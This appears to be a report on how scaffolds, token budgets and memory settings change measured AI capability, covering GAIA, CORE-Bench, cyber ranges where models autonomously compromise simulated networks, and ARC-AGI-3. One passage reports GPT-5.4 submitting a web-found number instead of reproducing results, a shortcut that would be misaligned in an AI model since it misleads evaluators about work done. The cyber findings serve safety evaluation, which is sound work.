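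METR cautions that its adaptations of the two scaffolds were rough, and that small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, might have improved the scores moderately. It also ran GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that may be much better at using Codex. METR doubts that this version would have more than doubled the time horizon, but even a smaller increase could matter for a safety decision.

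METR also found no major improvement in earlier trials of Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The worry about GPT-5 is somewhat less serious because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a Codex version.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

An outside evaluator also has to choose between scaffolds that have nothing to do with the developer. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three of these on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They were:

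- ReAct, in the default version from an open-source library of evaluations that AISI develops
- a planner-actor-rater scaffold, in which the model plans, then carries out the plan, then reviews the answer and either accepts it or starts another round
- a planner-then-executor scaffold, in which the model writes a plan without any tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation

Starace preregistered the hypotheses, then ran five models on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions.

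| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest gap, 28 points, is between Opus 4.7's scores in ReAct and in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. But these scores exclude runs that a software fault spoiled. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the planner-actor-rater score fell to 69.8% and the gap shrank to 14 points.

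The fault was an error code from Anthropic's web-fetching tool that Anthropic's programming library couldn't read. It spoiled 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in the planner-actor-rater scaffold but none in ReAct, which used a different web tool. The gap is 14 points if all 43 attempts would have failed anyway, and 31 if all would have succeeded. The 28-point figure assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other attempts. It may be slightly too high, because the fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed a long conversation, and long conversations probably come from harder questions.

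A bigger problem is that ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore changes both the loop and the tools. Opus's scores differed by only about 1 point between the two scaffolds with identical tools. Most of its 28-point gain could have come from the better tools, or from the written plan that both scaffolds require.

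Even when the tools were the same, the loop made a large difference for some models. Haiku did 26 points better with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, while Gemini did 11 points better with planner-then-executor. For the other three models, the difference was 4 points or less. An evaluator who used Haiku's best scaffold for every model would have underestimated Gemini.

Starace also switched off reasoning for every model, mainly to control costs, after originally planning to leave it on. Reasoning models normally work out an approach before they act, so a scaffold that makes the model write a plan probably helps more when reasoning is off. Evaluators who leave reasoning on might see smaller gaps.

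Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. With the spoiled runs removed, this was true of the Claude models at the easier level, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku and 3 for Opus. At the harder level, Opus had the largest gap. Its gap may have been small at the easier level because a strong model has little room to improve on easy questions, whatever the scaffold.

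### CORE-Bench and the switch to Claude Code

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project led by Princeton researchers, compares models on the same tasks with the same scaffolds. In one of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce results from published scientific papers by installing the right software, running the original code and answering questions about the output. The team ran most models on CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for these tasks.

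In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), results differed even between the team's own scaffolds. Opus 4.1 solved 51.1% of the 45 tasks with CORE-Agent and 35.6% with the project's general-purpose scaffold.

In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The scores below use the original scoring.

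| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points. The 95% that the team finally reported for Claude Code also includes 17 points from corrections to the scoring. The team accepted answers on eight tasks that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected, for instance over tiny rounding differences, and dropped a ninth task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. Comparing the final 95% with the original 42% would therefore mix the effects of the scaffold and the corrections.

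With CORE-Agent alone, the leaderboard would have ranked Opus 4.5 below the older Opus 4.1. So testing every model with the same scaffold can put them in the wrong order if the scaffold suits one of them badly.

The team wasn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic might have trained its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have hindered a stronger one.

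Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give a more complicated picture in a follow-up, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They removed or repaired tasks that had errors or allowed shortcuts, added ten new ones, and ran three models on the resulting 39 tasks. In the table, the developer's scaffold is Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.4. OpenCode is an open-source coding scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode |
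| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent has shrunk from 36 points to about 8, or three tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. It is hard to tell why the lead shrank, because both the tasks and the scoring had changed. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, which counts against the idea that newer Claude models simply need Anthropic's scaffold. The large gap is now with GPT-5.4, which solved 37 tasks in Codex and only 20 in CORE-Agent.

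Differences in the transcripts may help explain that gap. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a figure in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Across the models, reading answers off figures worked well after the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the model had given up on the original code. The models succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the specific fault that stopped the code from running, compared with 68% when they rewrote the program from scratch. They made direct repairs in 82% of cases in Codex and 49% in CORE-Agent.

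On one task, a faulty link in CORE-Agent's setup left GPT-5.4 with an empty data folder. The model searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Under METR's guidelines, this looks like a spurious failure, which an evaluator should fix before counting the score. Opus 4.6 encountered a similar fault in the same scaffold, repaired the links itself and solved the task.

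The conditions weren't fully equal. Nadgir and colleagues gave CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes but more retries. Opus 4.5 also had reasoning on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds.

Even the version of a scaffold can affect a model's score. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex than in the later version 0.130.0, where it ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

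Scaffolds with the same average can also succeed on different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solved in at least one scaffold. Counting a task as solved if any scaffold succeeds therefore raises the lower bound on what a model can do. Some of that gain would come from extra attempts alone, so a fair test would give each single scaffold as many attempts as all the scaffolds combined.

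### Similar scores at very different token counts

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much smaller differences in scores. Vats and Golev ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds. They kept the prompts largely the same and stopped each attempt after 15 minutes. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the tokens used per solved task (total tokens for all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes).

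| Scaffold | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

For each model, the scores differ by no more than 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The number of turns can't explain the gap in tokens, since the averages for Qwen were 22 and 18.

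Part of the 40-fold difference may come from how tokens were counted. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include text that the model rereads on each turn. Goose reports only its own single total, which is roughly 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A scaffold normally resends its instructions and the whole conversation each turn, so 750 seems too low to include all the reread text. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which Vats and Golev counted in the same way, differ by less than a factor of two. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one likely cause of the gap.

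Even so, token use affects elicitation because evaluators often set a fixed budget. Qwen used an average of about 570,000 tokens per attempt in OpenCode. A limit of 500,000, counted the same way, would cut off many of those attempts but might never affect a scaffold that uses fewer tokens. Two scaffolds that score equally under a generous budget could then score very differently under the tighter one.

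The types of failure also differed between scaffolds, in a similar pattern for both models. In Goose, the models most often stopped without a solution. In OpenHands-SDK, they often submitted wrong answers or ran out of turns. In OpenCode, they timed out more often, including in 10 of MiniMax's 50 attempts. Some of these attempts might have succeeded with a longer limit, so the close scores may partly reflect the 15-minute cutoff.

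Vats and Golev also cite a similar earlier result from Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of command-line tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, with a reported 65-fold difference in input tokens.

### Why the results differ

METR's test and the original CORE-Bench result are the most useful to compare, because both used Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. METR's test found no clear advantage for Claude Code over METR's own scaffold, while the CORE-Bench result showed a 36-point advantage over the outside evaluator's scaffold. Anthropic's training can't explain this difference on its own, since the model was the same, but the tasks and the outside evaluators' scaffolds were different.

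METR had put far more work into tuning for current models. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study. METR also had two scaffolds to choose from and checked failures for technical faults. The CORE-Bench team designed its benchmark when the best score was around 20%, and CORE-Agent's instructions may have suited the models of that time. Starace used ReAct without modification. Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK are all established coding scaffolds, so their similar scores are less surprising.

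The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task. In a programming task, a model with a command line can do most of the work whatever the surrounding software. GAIA questions often require finding something on the web, so a better search tool can change the score directly. CORE-Bench tasks require a model to fix problems with old software and sometimes read a figure, and the scaffold affects whether the model keeps trying to repair the code. Even within the coding study, models using OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69% of attempts to write a program from scratch, compared with 38% for the other two scaffolds. But that category had only eight tasks, and each model tried each task once.

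Training a model for a particular scaffold could still give developers an advantage. The CORE-Bench team expects this to become more common as more developers release scaffolds and fine-tune models to use them. So far, GPT-5.4's result in Codex fits the idea, but Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent does not. The coding study can't test it because none of its three scaffolds came from the developers of Qwen or MiniMax.

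Finally, most of these tests are small. In a 50-task test, each task is worth 2 points. The 8-point difference between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax has a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points, so the data are compatible with no difference or with one larger than Starace's 14-point figure for Opus. The gaps of 36 points for Opus 4.5 and 44 points for GPT-5.4 are too large to attribute to chance in which tasks were sampled, although the unequal settings might explain some of the GPT-5.4 gap.

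Outsiders can run Codex and Claude Code themselves, so this part of the elicitation gap is easier to check than the part that depends on fine-tuning. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score changes much. After its experience with Opus 4.5, the CORE-Bench team considered looking for scaffolds that suit particular models and asking outsiders to suggest better ones. That would bring its scores closer to each model's best performance, but the leaderboard would no longer compare every model in the same scaffold.

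## Experiments that change the token budget in cyber tests

Besides choosing the scaffold, an evaluator with only query access can run longer attempts or more of them. AISI has measured the effect of doing this in several fields, and it is large for hacking tasks.

The token budgets sound enormous partly because a model rereads the conversation at every step. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI counted every token a model read, wrote or used for reasoning, and compacted the conversation whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. When the conversation is that long, 2.5 million tokens cover about 19 steps and 100 million cover about 770.

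### Longer attempts

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an experiment that AISI ran with Irregular, a security company that also evaluates AI models. Each tested models on part of its private collection of hacking tasks, with far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month.

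Evaluators can let every attempt run to the token limit, record how many tokens each success used, and calculate what share would have succeeded under any smaller limit, so they don't have to test each budget separately.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. To show why this matters for safety, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

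Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. A fixed limit that did not hold back an old model can therefore hide much of what its successor can do. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

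AISI found, across its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute and millions on one that would take a person an hour. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are usually the ones that matter most for safety.

The effect of a larger token budget varies by field. McFadyen and colleagues also saw substantial gains in advanced maths and command-line work, but AISI reports that on a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Even where a model can do this, a larger budget doesn't guarantee a gain. When METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely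 changed.

### Repeated attempts

An evaluator can also spend tokens on fresh attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Getting to 95% takes 29 attempts.

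If each attempt succeeds with probability p, someone who stops at the first success needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by p. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. If one such run in ten succeeded, a success would cost about $850. That is not much of an obstacle, even though a 10% success rate may look reassuring. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate for much the same reason.

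The formula also limits what an evaluator can conclude from failures. If p = 0.1, all ten attempts fail about 35% of the time. An evaluator who sees no successes in ten attempts can rule out only success rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Attempts are often not independent. The easiest mistake is to put an average over many tasks into the formula. If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, its average success rate is 10%. After ten attempts at each task, it has still solved only 10% of them, not the 65% the formula gives.

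In AISI's example, the success rate is 5% for an attempt of 2 million tokens and 30% for one of 50 million. Twenty-five short attempts use as many tokens as one long one. Taken at face value, the formula gives the short attempts a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the long one. But if the 5% comes from a few easy tasks, repeating the short attempts will mostly solve those same tasks again. When McFadyen and colleagues divided fixed budgets in different ways, separate attempts helped most on question answering. They helped least on tasks like software engineering, where, as in hacking, the model builds on its earlier work in a persistent environment.

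Attempts on a real target may also affect one another. The first failure may alert the defenders and make the second attempt harder, or the attacker may learn something from it that makes the second attempt easier.

### AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack instead of solving a single puzzle. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. The model starts inside the network without login details and has to reach a protected database. The range has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

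AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per run in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It ran some older models more often at 10 million tokens than at 100 million, so those models' averages at the higher budgets come from as few as five runs.

According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance in AISI's range tests by up to 59%. This is almost certainly a relative gain. A gain of 59 percentage points would be about 19 of the 32 steps, but Opus 4.6, the best model before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, averaged only 16. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so to gain 19 it would have had to average only three with the smaller budget. If the 59% refers to Opus 4.6, that model went from about 10 steps to 16, a rise of 19 percentage points.

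Progress had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. By July 2026, AISI had seen no model complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could take over the network, however many times they repeated the test.

The table shows how many runs ended in a complete attack on The Last Ones and on "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates an industrial control system.

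| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None in the first report |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* both give the first GPT-5.5 count. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the later count but no reason for the change.

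Ten runs are too few to rank these models. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so chance could explain the rise from three to six for Mythos Preview. The newer version's three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, are better evidence of a real improvement. A developer may keep training a model after giving outsiders a version to test, so an accurate score for that version can understate what the developer's current version can do.

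### Compaction on OpenAI's ranges

A budget of 100 million tokens is of little use if the model loses access to what it found in the first million. On its own cyber ranges, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performs better when the scaffold uses compaction, and it concludes that leaving compaction out would under-elicit performance for certain models.

AISI already used compaction in its experiment with 50 million tokens, and Irregular did something similar, so neither seems to have made this mistake. But scaffolds can compact a conversation in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues used the default method in AISI's open-source evaluation library. They deliberately chose simple, general techniques and describe their results as a lower bound. A developer could tune its method to one model, or train the model to write better summaries. Two evaluators could therefore report the same model and token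 budget but different scores.

OpenAI and AISI also used different ranges, so their results for GPT-5.5 are not paired scores. The comparison on OpenAI's ranges is useful mainly as a warning to outside evaluators whose scaffolds have no compaction.

### Why AISI caps other tests at 2.5 million tokens

For its long-running measure of progress, AISI calculates a time horizon from its narrower hacking tasks. It deliberately gives each model a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, a setup its own researchers warn against. AISI's time horizon requires an 80% chance of success, rather than the 50% METR uses.

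AISI gives two reasons for the cap. Keeping the setup fixed makes new models comparable with old ones. And without the cap, the best models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, because it needs some failures to estimate where success becomes unlikely. Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

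For the strongest models, AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is an extrapolation: the longest task in the suite took about 12 hours when AISI described it. Even so, the 2-hour figure greatly understates what these models can do.

The cap is meant to keep comparisons over time consistent, but it also makes progress look slower. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra budget.

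Some comparisons between models hold despite the cap. With it, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from China, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI got the same result at 50 million tokens. The capped test was good enough to show how far one model trailed another, though it understated what both could do.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy

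The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network where AISI planted weaknesses for models to find. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

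AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help.

| Model | Finished runs that solved the range | Median time per solution | Median cost per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

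The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't apply to the public versions with their safeguards on. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. No security team was watching the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

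This fault probably helped the model, whereas most evaluation faults lower scores. Success shows that the model could break into the network AISI ran, which was somewhat easier than the one AISI had designed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failure in every attempt suggests the task was still hard.

OpenAI's own assessment is consistent with this. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, above the "High" level used in its tests of gpt-oss. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

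OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating. After preliminary tests of Astra, it wrote that it could not rule out Critical, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. Constantin reports that AISI judged its own results to support a Critical rating for both Astra models. AISI and OpenAI therefore agree on which models are Critical, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated lower, failed AISI's test.

The agreement is encouraging, but one simulated network covers only part of the definition. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second route, and it lacked active defenders and the variety of real critical systems. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so its findings may have informed OpenAI's rating, in which case the two judgements are not independent.

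GPT-6 Astra is further from the maximum score on Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the most difficult group.

### Whether outsiders can afford the tokens

A public institute, and probably a well-funded nonprofit, could afford to run these tests on a single model at the published prices. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. At that average, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in its full suite would cost about $4,800. Ten runs of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850. Twelve Zero Energy runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000, and eleven at GPT-6 Astra's median price would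 cost about $4,700.

Open models can be far cheaper to run than closed ones. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token cyber range run at $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Thorough elicitation requires an evaluator to try several scaffolds, reasoning settings and versions of a model, which quickly raises the cost. Larger token budgets could be a bigger problem. AISI notes that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A billion tokens cost about $850 at the Opus price, so if hacking tasks came to need that many, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $400,000.

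A developer can run its own model without paying the list price, so it may be able to use a larger token budget than an outside evaluator. Under AISI's logarithmic pattern, a tenfold difference in budget is about 3.3 doublings. At 5.4 points per doubling, as in AISI's example, the outside evaluator would measure a score about 18 points lower. The real gap would depend on the task and on whether scores kept rising with the budget.

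An evaluator could save money by choosing the token budget with the lowest cost per success. AISI found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It later rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice when money is limited, but the score may keep rising beyond it, because the model may solve a few hard tasks with more tokens even if those tokens are wasted on the rest.

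Tokens are also only part of the expense. AISI needed five months and outside specialists to build Zero Energy, and the first models to solve it did so in every completed run. Building each new range takes skilled labour, which a small nonprofit may find harder to get than computing power.

To make testing cheaper, AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs. It also wants to identify "minimum informative budgets", at which extra computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. On The Last Ones, 100 million tokens was too few to find that point.

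## One model scored two ways on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, created ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI agents. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two scaffolds and published both sets of scores. The model scored far higher in the scaffold that cost less to run, because the two scaffolds handled its memory differently. In AISI's hacking tests, by contrast, models usually scored higher when they could use more tokens.

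### How the games and the scoring work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees the new grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them could finish it.

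The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a completed level earns

(h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. (The ratio h/a can count for at most 1.15, so a lucky shortcut can't distort the total.) A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25% for the level, and a model that needs 100 gets 1%.

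Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that completes only the first three levels, using as many actions as a person, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it used twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%. The final score is the average across games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower a model's score. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that takes five times as many actions as a person on one level, but completing the level at that pace would earn only 4% anyway. A score of 100% is well above that of the average human tester, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates at about 48%.

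ARC Prize divides its 135 games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, and developers can tune their systems on them. Official scores come from 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize sends to developers' models under agreements that the developers will not keep the data. It reserves the other 55 for its prize competition. Public scores don't count for the official leaderboard. To show why, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

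ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether the public or semi-private games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* report, from April 2026, describes the public games as materially easier, but the testing policy in place in November describes them as harder. Either way, scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable.

### What the Standard harness discarded

ARC Prize's official scaffold, now called the Standard harness, is deliberately minimal. Every model gets the same few sentences of instructions and no tools. ARC Prize tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

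But a reasoning model does much of its thinking in private text before it replies, and OpenAI found that the harness discarded this text after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was studying, could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so a record of that length holds at most 42 grids. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so the harness could drop the record of a level's start before the model reached the end.

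A reader of the transcripts who didn't know about these limits could easily blame the model. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had both scored below 0.5%. It found three common failures: the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out the general rule, mistook the game for a familiar one such as Tetris, or completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next. ARC Prize treated all three as weaknesses of the models.

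### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at how GPT-5.6 Sol had played. In July 2026, its researchers connected the model to the games through OpenAI's newer programming interface, the Responses API. They turned on retained reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping the oldest messages. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

An outside evaluator couldn't have reproduced retained reasoning just by writing a better scaffold. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the model's full private reasoning, so a scaffold can't save it as ordinary text. Instead, the scaffold passes back an identifier for the previous response, and OpenAI's system restores the reasoning.

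On the public set, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The model spent less time reasoning before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in ARC Prize's tests.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, but any developer can repeat the experiment with the same games and settings. The two scores don't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI changed both. They also don't prove that ARC Prize misread the earlier transcripts, which came from other models. Still, a model that loses its reasoning after every move might well fail to build a general rule or learn from the previous level. Under METR's guidelines, that would count as a spurious failure. Some of the failures were probably real,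 since even with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

The official score for GPT-5.6 Sol is 7.8%, which OpenAI quotes in the same post without naming the task set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) identifies 7.8% as the semi-private score and 13.3% as the public one. The settings therefore roughly tripled the public score, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would suggest almost a fivefold increase, but those two scores come from different sets of games.

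The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* did mix them, comparing OpenAI's 38.3% with both the 7.8% and the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores in the Opus 5 comparison come from different models, games and scaffolds. ARC Prize may also have underestimated Opus 5, because it tested the model at only one level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes this to a short testing window.

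### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. ARC Prize ran the model on the semi-private games in two ways for *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward whatever notes it wrote. ARC Prize had reworded its instructions earlier in the year to invite models to do this, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter harness used the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

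| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
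| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. When the effort level is the same, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 points at high.

The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every reasoning level, so spending doesn't explain the gap. It cost about a third less at max and less than half as much at high. ARC Prize also compared 167 cases, including some on public games, in which Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning level in both harnesses. The Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in these cases and were about 3.7 times as fast.

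Extra reasoning raised the score in the Standard harness but didn't make up for the lost memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with it set to max.

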